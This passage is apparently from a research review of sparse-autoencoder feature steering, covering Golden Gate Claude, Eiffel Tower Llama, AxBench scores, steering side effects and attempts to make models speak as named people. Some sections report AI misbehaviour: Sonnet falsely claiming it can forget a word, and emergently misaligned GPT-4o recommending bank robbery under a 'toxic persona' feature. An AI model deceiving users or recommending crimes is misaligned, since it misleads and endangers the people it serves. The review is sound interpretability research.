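and the later layers run on x′ instead of x. The team makes this change at every token, in the user's message as well as in the reply. Keeping the error is important because the SAE leaves up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Without it, the model would get worse even if c equalled the feature's current strength.

Suppose a feature never rises above 5 in ordinary text, and the researchers clamp it to ten times that, so c is 50. On a token where the feature is inactive, they add 50d to the activation. On a token where it has a strength of 4, they add 46d. Many other studies more simply add the same amount to every token. Adding 50d to both of these tokens would bring the feature to 50 on the first and 54 on the second. Clamping a feature to zero is the same as ablating it. The researchers can also choose a negative c, although the encoder never produces a negative strength.

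Clamping changes only one term in the sum, but it can make interference that is harmless at normal strengths large enough to activate other features. In the earlier example with Franklin and Crick, a bias of −0.5 on the Crick feature cancelled the false reading of 0.5 that Franklin causes at a strength of 1. If someone raises Franklin to 10, the false reading is 5 and the bias leaves 4.5 of it. The SAE would then show Crick as strongly active, and later layers of the model might respond as if the text were about him too.

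### Why the strength is hard to choose

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature outside its normal range to get an interesting effect. They suspect this is because they changed only one feature at a time. An ordinary passage about the Golden Gate Bridge would probably activate several related features together, so one feature on its own has to be unusually strong to make up for the missing ones.

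The useful strength varied by feature, and the team mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, Sonnet typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated forever.

Strong steering may make a model repeat the same prediction because it makes the activations at different tokens nearly identical. For example, two unrelated tokens might have activations of length 1 at right angles to each other. Adding a steering vector of length 0.5, at right angles to both, gives them a cosine similarity of 0.2, so they are still easy to tell apart. Adding one of length 10 gives them a similarity of 0.99, so the later layers receive almost the same input at both tokens.

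### Golden Gate Claude

When researchers set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. They had labeled the feature using only texts that activate it, and it would otherwise have been inactive in that conversation, so this is good evidence that the label describes something the model uses.

In the same week of May 2024, Anthropic put a steered version of Sonnet online for 24 hours and called it Golden Gate Claude. According to Anthropic, it brought up the bridge in reply to most questions, even when the bridge wasn't relevant. When a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When a user asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that can't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When a user asked what it imagined it looked like, it usually said it looked like the bridge.

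Only the last of these examples is about the model itself. If Claude brings up the bridge in every answer, it will also do so when asked about itself, so its claim to be the bridge may not be a separate effect.

Anthropic stresses that nobody had told Claude to play a role or trained it on new data, and it describes the method as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The change is precise in that it affects a single direction, but its effect on the answers was much less precise.

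Other features needed different strengths. When a user tells Sonnet to forget a word, it falsely replies that it can. Clamping a feature for internal conflict to twice its maximum made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it can't forget anything. Clamping a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum made Sonnet alternate between racist abuse and condemning itself for that abuse, so even at this strength the feature did not replace the rest of Sonnet's behaviour.

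### An Eiffel Tower version of Llama

A 2025 attempt to repeat the demo outside Anthropic used the Eiffel Tower as its subject and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model with 32 layers. In layer 15, the SAE had one feature that clearly stood for the tower, and its maximum strength in ordinary text was 4.77.

The range of useful strengths turned out to be narrow, and it depended on the question.

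| Question | Strength 8 | Strength 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | Claims to be a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| A request for business ideas | No obvious effect | Clearly mentions the Eiffel Tower |

No single strength worked for both "Who are you?" and the request for business advice. The model claimed to be the tower at a strength that barely affected its advice, so a changed answer to "Who are you?" doesn't necessarily mean a deeper change. That question may be easier to influence. In some replies, the model claimed to be the tower and then took it back.

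Strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish, which ruled out using ten times the feature's maximum, as in Anthropic's experiment. That would mean adding a vector of length 47.7, about three times the length of a typical activation in this layer, which is around 15. The best results came at about half the length of a typical activation, or roughly twice the feature's maximum. It is unclear why ten times the maximum worked in Sonnet. The bridge feature's maximum may be small compared with Sonnet's activations, in which case multiples of the maximum aren't comparable between the two models.

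To compare steering with prompting, the experimenters used a scoring method from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*. A language model gives each answer a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer that only praises the Eiffel Tower therefore scores 0 if the user asked for a recipe.

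On 400 prompts, the steered model averaged 0.44 overall, while an unsteered Llama told to mention the tower in every response averaged 1.67. The lowest overall score above zero is 1, so at least 56% of the steered answers failed completely on one or more of the three criteria. The biggest problem was fluency, where steering averaged 0.78 and prompting 1.55.

Clamping the feature brought the tower into the answers more reliably than adding a fixed amount, without making them worse in other ways. Making word choice less random and penalizing repetition together improved fluency.

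The experimenters also tried steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers, in case one feature captured only part of the concept. They used an automated search to choose the strengths, but the overall score was only slightly higher than with a single feature. The features may have been largely redundant, or the search may have missed better settings because scores varied so much between answers. Similarly, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found on three other tasks that steering more of the top-ranked features did not steadily improve results with any ranking method it tested. Beyond a certain number, unhelpful features began to outweigh the useful ones.

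### AxBench: 500 concepts

The Eiffel Tower could have been an unlucky choice of concept. Wu and colleagues had already compared steering with prompting on a much larger scale in AxBench, a benchmark that uses 500 concepts taken from the labels of Gemma Scope features. They tested the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B at two layers each.

For each concept, the researchers took ten ordinary user instructions and tried 14 steering strengths. They used five instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to measure the result. For the prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the user's request.

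| Method | What it needs | Average overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | Example answers and extra trained weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | Examples, to train one direction | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Examples, to average their activations | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | A feature with the right label | 0.165 |

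Answers steered with an SAE feature scored 0.165 on average, so at least 83% of them must have scored zero. Prompting also improved much more with a larger model, from about 0.7 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while SAE steering stayed between 0.14 and 0.19 on both.

To compute the difference in means, the researchers separately averaged the model's activations over 72 examples with the concept and 72 without it, then subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction scored higher than the SAE feature, although SAE features had done better in Anthropic's own comparison.

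Templeton and colleagues took seven features that had steered Sonnet successfully and calculated a similar direction for each from one or two examples of each kind. For gender bias and agreement, the direction worked about as well as the feature. For secrecy, flattery, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only the feature worked, even after they tuned the direction's strength by hand.

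The two results don't really conflict. Anthropic started from features already known to work, and one or two examples are too few to average out everything irrelevant to the concept. Its researchers expected that other methods might do as well or better with more examples. For a well-known person like Rosalind Franklin, 72 passages would be easy to collect, so a researcher who already has her in mind may not need an SAE to steer a model towards her.

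AxBench has weaknesses too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. If the label is wrong, the steered model gets a low score for failing to mention something the feature was never about. They also tried picking the feature that best detected each concept in their examples, but the score fell slightly, to 0.157, so a feature that recognizes a concept well evidently doesn't always produce it well.

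### Choosing features by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tried to separate these two abilities. They used the model's weights to calculate which 20 tokens each feature's direction makes most likely, and then gave each feature two scores.

The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list. The output score measures whether turning up the feature really makes the listed tokens more likely. The researchers ran the model on the neutral words "In my experience," with the feature turned up a long way, and found the listed token with the highest rank. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

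output score = (1 − r/V) × p, minus the same quantity without steering

Their examples show how different the two kinds of feature can be. One feature in an early layer of Gemma responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Turning it up had no useful effect at moderate strengths, and at high strengths the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for hair in a late layer has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When it was turned up to the right strength, the model produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

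Few features scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of the model mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. Features in between scored low on both. This matters for person features because Anthropic's all come from Sonnet's middle layer. But the Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from that layer too, so some features there can clearly steer well.

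Arad and colleagues then ran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B again, leaving out features with low output scores.

| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE feature, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE feature, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

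They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing with the original AxBench scores. Their own scores were already higher than those before they removed any features, probably because they also steered differently in other ways. Compared with their own earlier scores, choosing features by output score improved the result by 86% in one layer and 21% in the other.

The comparison also favours the SAE, because removing a feature removes its concept from the SAE's average, while the score for prompting still covers all 500 concepts. If Franklin's feature has a low output score, someone who wants to steer towards her can't switch to a different person, so the output score is useful to them mainly as a warning.

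### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame the labels more than the features. They labeled features with the tags users give posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum, instead of having a language model describe each feature. A feature got a tag if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts and, for each forum, the 50 best matches that also passed an output-score test.

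They then clamped these features in Gemma 2 9B, choosing the strength separately for each one. On several forums, the average score was about as high as LoRA's in the original benchmark. Prompting still scored higher overall, partly because the simpler labels raised its scores too. The gap had mostly closed on the concept score, with steering bringing in the right subject nearly as reliably as a prompt did, but the steered answers were less fluent or less relevant to the request.

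Dropping the output score test made only a modest difference, so the better labels seem to have mattered more in this experiment. But the researchers tested only the best matches, which are likely to be popular topics. Their method would be hard to use for a person who has fewer than 50 posts written about them. They also couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs from Llama Scope.

The examples show the effects of steering more clearly than the averages do. With a feature for alcohol turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about drinking too much. With a feature for ornithology turned up, it answered a question about the life of Walt Disney by describing him as a plain, mousy-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. In the second answer, one feature changed who the text was about, yet the language model judging it scored it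 0 on whether it included the concept. The researchers found several such errors, so AxBench probably underrates steering somewhat.

Jørgensen and Hansen still don't recommend steering for practical use. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, for checking that a feature's label is right. They also point out that prompting is very hard to beat, because chat models are trained to follow instructions.

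Steering sometimes matches or beats a prompt. In the experiment on literary translators, 40 features reproduced a translator's style about as well as 20 example translations. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found two features that made Gemma 2 9B write entirely in lowercase in 91% and 92% of its answers. Asking for lowercase in the prompt produced it in 80% of answers, and with neither steering nor that request the figure was 0%. The test is narrow because it checks only for lowercase letters, not the quality of the answer.

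To avoid the endless repetition that constant steering can cause, Xie also suggests starting with a strong added vector and weakening it with each new token. The feature then influences how the answer begins, and the model continues more or less normally. In maths problems, this let a single feature start Gemma on a step-by-step solution. The same approach might suit a feature that only has to introduce a subject, but a feature meant to keep up a character would need to stay strong for longer.

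### When the label doesn't describe the effect

The two lowercase features also show that labels can be misleading. Their descriptions are about things like audio and punctuation, and nothing in them suggests an effect on capital letters. Xie found the opposite problem with JSON, a format for structured data. Three features had labels related to JSON, but turning them up produced valid JSON in only 44%, 26% and 0% of answers. Adding the word "JSON" to the end of the prompt worked 67% of the time.

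A feature can also have different effects at different strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied features whose strongest examples contain phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The natural label for such a feature is "AI self-disclaimer", and one would expect the number of disclaimers to rise and fall with its strength.

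In Qwen3-1.7B, disclaimers became rarer in both directions. Normally, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about itself contained a disclaimer. This fell to 34.4% with the feature turned up, and to zero at twice that strength. At the lower strength, the answers sounded like a philosopher's and described the model as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Most of these answers soon became repetitive, and only 12 of 96 were free of obvious repetition.

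A feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a much cleaner result. Turning it down reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as one would expect from its label. It also raised the share of answers written mainly as "we" from 6% to 100%, which no one would expect from the label. The text was about as varied as normal.

The researchers checked the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other clear switch of this kind. That doesn't show that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths that changed its way of speaking. Testing a feature at only one strength can miss an important part of what it does. A researcher who turned up a Franklin feature and saw the model speak in the first person as a scientist would need to try other strengths, and other features, before concluding that the feature stands for being Franklin.

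Their study also found a weakness in the usual checks on steered text, which look for very short answers or single words repeated many times in a row. At the strength where Qwen spoke like a philosopher, its vocabulary was less than half as varied as usual, but these checks detected no problems because it was repeating whole phrases rather than single words. Reports that a steered model remained coherent are therefore less reassuring if they rely on such checks.

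### Side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) was a follow-up to the bridge demo. The researchers steered 29 of Sonnet's features, each at strengths from −20 to 20, and measured the effect on social bias, political views and general knowledge.

At steering strengths between −5 and 5, Sonnet's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed close to normal. Outside that range the score dropped sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The range was the same for all 29 features tested. The bridge feature was not one of the 29, but setting it to 10 times its maximum would be well outside that range.

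Even within the safe range, the effects were hard to predict. Turning a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 up to 5 raised Sonnet's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposing abortion made Sonnet choose anti-abortion answers much more often, as expected. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, whereas a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9 points. The abortion feature does not appear to be active on text about immigration, so looking at the examples that activate it most strongly would not have revealed this effect.

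Some side effects were welcome, as when turning up either of two features, one for neutrality and one for considering several perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories of one test with little or no loss of accuracy. But unwanted side effects are a problem for any attempt to steer a model towards a person. A feature for a politician could shift the model's opinions on subjects unrelated to that politician's views, and a user who checked only whether the model mentioned the right person would not notice.

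Steering can also harm the ability a feature seems to represent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) turned up the three features in Gemma 3 12B that ranked highest in a search for reasoning features. On a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. On competition maths problems, two of the features lowered accuracy and the third made no difference.

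Turning down several features together can do damage that testing them one at a time doesn't reveal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen that they could turn down individually without affecting ordinary tasks. When they turned down all three, the model still produced the outline of a tomato soup recipe, but with meaningless codes in place of some of the content. Such codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they changed the activations by a similar amount in random directions.

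Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether researchers can predict which features will cause side effects before steering them. For 300 features in each of four models, the study measured how consistent each feature's effect was across different texts and how many other features changed in a later layer. Simple properties of a feature, such as how close its direction is to others in the dictionary, partly predicted both measures. In GPT-2, features predicted to be safe had more consistent effects and changed fewer other features. The predictions were much less useful in Gemma 2 2B, and the best predictors differed from model to model.

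In GPT-2, the best predictor was how densely other features are packed around a feature in the dictionary. That could be a problem for person features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature has features for Alcatraz and Gavin Newsom nearby, and a famous scientist's feature could similarly have many for colleagues, discoveries and institutions.

Prompts have side effects as well. In a small comparison, Anthropic used prompts instead of features to shift Sonnet's answers on abortion and immigration. Prompts aimed at one topic were about as effective as the features, and they also affected answers on the other topic to a similar degree.

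## How does a model represent who is speaking, and can one feature change it?

When a chat model writes "I", the word can refer to its usual assistant persona, a character the user has asked it to play, or a character in a story. To make a model speak as Richard Feynman, and not just talk about him, turning up a Feynman feature has to change who "I" refers to. Researchers have found features and directions that affect who is speaking, but they have not shown that any of them stands for a real individual.

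### What Claude 3 Sonnet's features suggest about the Assistant

Companies train chat models to play a default character, known as the Assistant persona. Templeton and colleagues looked for features related to it in Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked the model questions about itself, noted the most active features, and removed any that were also active on a similarly worded question about the weather. The remaining features included ones for robots, destructive AI, ghosts, being trapped, emotions, consciousness and the capacity for moral choice.

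The researchers conclude that Sonnet's representation of its own persona draws on common tropes about AI and is heavily anthropomorphized. They caution that active features for dangerous AI or consciousness don't mean that Sonnet has malicious goals or is conscious. For example, a feature for emotions might be active when Sonnet tells a user that it has no emotions.

Some other features were active on chats about a wide variety of subjects. The most reliable of these came from the 1M dictionary, even though its training text contained no chats with Sonnet. In ordinary text, this feature responds to dialogue with labelled speakers, such as a host or a secretary, and to the idea of an assistant. Clamping it to −2 times its maximum made Sonnet drop the Assistant persona and answer questions in a more human-like way.

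A single feature can therefore affect who seems to be speaking. But this experiment only weakened one character and didn't specify a replacement. Templeton and colleagues also present the feature's role in the Assistant persona as speculation, and cite the clamping result as one piece of evidence for it.

### Assistant, role-play and story in Gemma

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed feature-level study of speakers. It examines Gemma 3 4B, an open chat model with 34 layers, in three settings. In the Assistant setting, the model answered users normally. In the role-play setting, it was instructed to be one of four characters: Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; or a dog named Poppy. In the story setting, the user asked for a story in which a character expresses an emotion.

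The researchers expected emotional conversations to bring out the differences between speakers. They took 100 everyday messages and rewrote each one to express 25 emotions, directed at the model, at the user or at someone else. That made 7,500 messages for the Assistant and 7,500 for each of the four characters. Another 5,000 story requests brought the total to 42,500 samples, each with a 50-token reply.

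They used Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with about 65,000 features at layers 9, 17 and 22. They looked only at places where they expected the model to represent the speaker, which were the five tokens between the user's turn and the model's, "you" in the user's message, and "I" in the reply. At the three layers, 11,755, 31,357 and 26,364 features were active in these places. The team narrowed them down in four steps:

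1. Keep features that are active often enough, with a threshold of 40% of samples for the tokens between turns and 60% for the pronouns.
2. Drop features that are about equally active for the Assistant, all four characters and the stories.
3. For the tokens between turns, drop features that disappear when the instruction has different wording, such as "Respond as" instead of "You are".
4. Turn each remaining feature up and down on 12 new prompts, and keep those with a consistent effect on the text.

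This left 108, 225 and 196 features. A language model judged the effects in the last step, and its judgments matched a human annotator's about 92% of the time. Roughly half the features belonged to one of four classes.

| Class | What turning up the feature does | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Makes the text more vivid and literary | 27 | 35 | 30 |
| Tone | Gives the text a certain manner, such as childlike or gritty | 5 | 48 | 36 |
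| Concept | Brings in a subject, such as dogs or teaching | 2 | 24 | 42 |
| Assistant-inducing | Brings in the Assistant's habits, commentary or AI identity | 8 | 5 | 2 |

Most of the others affected grammar and layout or had no clear pattern. As a check, the team also steered with 50 random directions per layer. A few changed the tone or introduced a subject, but none brought in the Assistant.

The characters become more distinct in later layers. At layer 9 they have few features of their own. By layer 17, Jamy has features for hard work and a gritty tone, Jane has features for teaching and a friendly tone, and Poppy has features for young children and a childlike tone. Turning up a childlike feature in the Assistant setting changed Gemma's style, but it still spoke as an AI assistant, calling itself "a really big helper, like a super smart robot".

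The Assistant-inducing features do three things. Some replace a character with the Assistant, which then discusses how it would play the role. Others leave the character in place but make it say that it is an AI. The rest add the Assistant's habits, such as asking whether it can help or comforting the user. The researchers measured how often these habit features were active in each setting. In Llama 3.1 8B, they did the same for features of the Assistant's habits and identity together.

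| Average share of samples in which a feature is active | Assistant | Role-play | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, habits | 82% | 57% | At most 2.2% |
| Llama, habits and identity | 74% | 56% | At most 0.1% |

Danilov and colleagues conclude that role-played characters, unlike story characters, keep a core of the Assistant. Even the narrow feature for being Gemma, a language model made by Google, was active in 11% to 68% of samples for the four characters. The Assistant also shared many more features with role-play (30, 44 and 24 at the three layers) than with stories (1, 7 and 4).

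However, the settings differ in more than the speaker. The role-played characters received nearly the same messages as the Assistant, but the story requests were completely different. One of the habit features makes the model validate the user's emotions, and it was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and all four characters. It may have been active because the user had just expressed an emotion, regardless of who was replying. A story request gives the model no such emotion to validate.

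The steering results are better evidence because turning up nearly all of the habit features changed the role-played characters but not the story characters. Using the same character in both settings would make the comparison fairer, but the team chose different ones so that features for a particular character would not inflate the overlap.

Role-play differs from the Assistant partly in what the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode. Two layer 9 features seem to contribute to it. One of them was active in 4.3% of Assistant samples, but in all story samples and nearly all samples for Jamy, the robot and Poppy. It was active in 45% of samples for Jane, whose style is closest to the Assistant's. When the team turned both features down, Gemma sounded like an assistant trying to play a character.

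This mode can also appear without any request for role-play. In the Assistant setting, the same feature was active in 23% of samples with a stressed user and 16% with an angry one, and Gemma sometimes replied in a theatrical style with stage directions. In Llama, by contrast, the equivalent feature was inactive at the start of 12 emotional conversations of ten turns each, but rose to the level seen in role-play by the fourth turn. It stayed close to zero in 12 neutral conversations.

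The Llama check, which used a larger model and SAEs from a different team, reproduced the main pattern, so the result is unlikely to be specific to Gemma. But both tests used short replies, the same four characters and the same synthetic English messages. The cutoffs were partly guesswork, and the researchers don't claim that the two immersion features are necessary or sufficient for role-play.

None of the four characters is a real person, but if the pattern also holds for Feynman, asking a model to play him would change many features at once and leave part of the Assistant in place. A Feynman feature would probably belong with the concept features, like the ones for dogs and teaching. Turning it up on its own might just make the model mention physics and bongo drums.

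### Directions for characters and traits

Researchers can also study speakers without an SAE, by averaging activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Each model gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the activations over the rest.

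The roles differed most along a line with bards and ghosts towards one end and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant was close to the second end. The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as

axis = average activation as the Assistant − average activation across the roles

They told the models to take on everyday jobs and asked questions such as "Where did you come from?" Without steering, Qwen answered that it was a language model, even when told to be an economist. Steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With still stronger steering, it said that it prayed to the god of the code. Gemma and Llama also became mystical and theatrical under the strongest steering.

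Moving along one direction can therefore make a model claim to be human. But the instruction supplied the profession, and Qwen invented the name and birthplace. The axis controls how far the model is from its usual character, but not which character it adopts.

Some of this structure exists before chat training. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as people in helpful roles, such as therapists and consultants.

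Models also move along the axis without steering. They stayed near the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness. The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variance in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A persona therefore seems to depend heavily on what the user has just said.

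To keep models near the Assistant, the researchers set a minimum, τ, for the activation's projection onto the axis. If h is the activation and v is the axis, the new activation is

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, this adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is above 5, nothing changes. Doing this in several layers cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four benchmarks.

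Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions for single traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts with a plain description of a trait and calculates a difference in means, like the one in AxBench. Researchers can monitor the trait or suppress it by steering with a negative strength. Others have since extracted ten vectors, two for each of the Big Five personality dimensions, and combined them. A combination might describe Feynman's personality, but it would fit many other people equally well.

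Single SAE features can affect personality too. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) searched for features that were active on one end of a Big Five dimension, such as extraversion, and inactive on the other. Some features that responded to a trait in the input had little effect on the output, so they tested each candidate by steering before keeping it. They report that steering with the features they kept could shift the model's behaviour in either direction.

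OpenAI's persona features are also single SAE features, and they come closer to representing a whole character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied why training GPT-4o on bad advice in one narrow field makes it behave badly in others. For example, after training on incorrect car maintenance advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

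The researchers compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after this kind of training. They steered with 1,000 of those that had increased the most and identified the ten that affected misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o respond like a comically evil character, and turning it down in the badly trained models reduced their misbehaviour.

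The toxic persona feature changed only some of the model's behavior. It increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors.

### Would turning up a Feynman feature make a model Feynman?

The objection is that a Feynman feature responds to mentions of him, mostly in text by other people, and being written about is different from being the speaker. Whether this is right depends on what "being Feynman" involves. A convincing imitation has at least four components, and an experiment can change one without changing the others.

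| Component | What to check in the steered model |
|---|---|
| First-person claim | Does it say that it is Feynman? |
| Facts | Does it describe his life and work correctly, as its own? |
| Style | Does it talk like him, even about subjects he never discussed? |
| Persistence | Does it stay in character through other tasks, challenges and a long conversation? |

The first-person claim is the easiest to produce. One feature made Claude say that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, and another made Llama say that it was a large metal structure. Neither feature was specifically about speaking, so a Feynman feature might well make a model say "I am Richard Feynman". This would show that a feature for a subject can sometimes change the speaker. But it would be weak evidence of anything more, because the claim could just be a side effect of bringing Feynman into every answer, as it could be with the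 bridge.

The best result for facts comes from Yona and colleagues, who switched on a neuron for one entity, such as Barack Obama, and got the model to answer questions about that entity without seeing the name. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, also steered which meaning a model gave to an ambiguous prompt, including which Newton it was about. Both experiments changed who the model was talking about, but neither tested whether it would present those facts as its own life story. When Qwen did tell its own life story, the story was made up.

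Style is easier to change than facts. Single features have made models sound childlike or villainous. Beaglehole and colleagues used directions in every layer to make Llama write in Shakespearean English, and Scalena and colleagues used 40 features to imitate a particular translator. But a feature that responds to mentions of Feynman has mostly responded to text by biographers, journalists and forum users, so turning it up might make a model write like them rather than like Feynman.

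Persistence has the least evidence behind it. Researchers usually steer the model the whole time it writes, so their results don't show whether the character would last without steering. Even with constant steering, the Eiffel Tower version of Llama sometimes took back its claim. A better test would be to steer for the first few replies, stop, and then ask for help with something unrelated, such as a tax return. If the character continued, the cause could still be the earlier replies, which remain in the conversation.

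As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test in which researchers amplified an SAE feature for a named person and measured these four components. In the closest experiment, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B imitate public figures, including Alan Turing, Marie Curie, Albert Einstein and Stephen Hawking.

They computed their directions from contrasting prompts rather than taking them from an SAE. For each target, they wrote five prompts designed to bring out the person or trait and five designed to bring out the opposite or neutral behaviour, and combined each with 20 questions. They took the difference between the two groups' mean activations and added it at layer 15 at various strengths, then compared this with telling the model who to be. GPT-4.1 scored how well the answers showed the target, from 0 to 100.

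| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Types of person, such as a pirate or an athlete | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did as well as prompting for personality traits but much worse for real people. Bas and Novak think this is because playing Curie requires specific knowledge of her life, which is hard to supply with a single direction. Steering also lowered the average coherence score across all targets to 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting.

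This result is evidence against one direction being enough to make a model act like a particular person. The direction came from prompts meant to make the model act like Einstein, so it should be at least as relevant to speaking as him as a feature for mentions of him would be. But the experiment changed only one layer of one fairly small model. It also gave each answer a single score for resemblance, which doesn't show whether the imitation failed on facts or style, or whether the model claimed to be Einstein.

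### Larger models and sets of features

A better experiment might have more success. The toxic persona feature affected GPT-4o's answers to many kinds of request, and Wang and colleagues limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. If a large model can learn a single feature for a recognizable villain, it might also learn one for speaking as a very famous person, given enough interviews, letters and imitations in its training data. However, speaking as a real person requires accurate biographical details, which a stock villain doesn't need.

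A larger model alone may not make SAE steering work better. In AxBench, the larger of the two Gemma models did better with prompting but not with SAE steering. Both models are small by current standards, though, so this is weak evidence about steering in the largest models.

An SAE trained on a chat model's own activations might also help. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used one for Llama 3.1 8B and found a feature for encyclopedic descriptions of what AI can do. Its typical vocabulary appeared in 50–80% of answers to unrelated requests, such as one for a soup recipe, and 83% of the answers passed a strict test for repetition and variety. When they forced a feature's vocabulary into such answers in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, using an SAE trained on the base model, the text broke down. The models also differ, so the SAE may not explain the different results.

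Researchers can also change several features together. In Qwen, turning up three features related to philosophy and wonder put philosophical vocabulary into 89% of answers to practical requests. Turning up just one of them, with a similar overall change to the activations, did so in 56%. But none of the answers produced with all three features passed the test for repetition and variety.

The results of Danilov and colleagues suggest which features a set for Feynman might contain. A researcher could turn up the features for immersion, turn down those for the Assistant's identity, and add features for Feynman's subjects and tone. Gwern's author profile might supply some of the features for style. Jørgensen and Hansen found that better labels make features much more useful for steering, so better labels would also help the researcher choose the set. Beaglehole and colleagues made Llama dishonest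 and Shakespearean at the same time by combining directions.

The most direct way to find the set would be to tell a model that it is Feynman, record which features change, and then reproduce those changes without the instruction. This could work about as well as the prompt if the SAE's features capture enough of the change. But success would show that the model represents being Feynman with many features, most of which probably have other uses. The researcher would have to leave out the Feynman feature itself and see which of the four components gets worse to find out how much it contributes.
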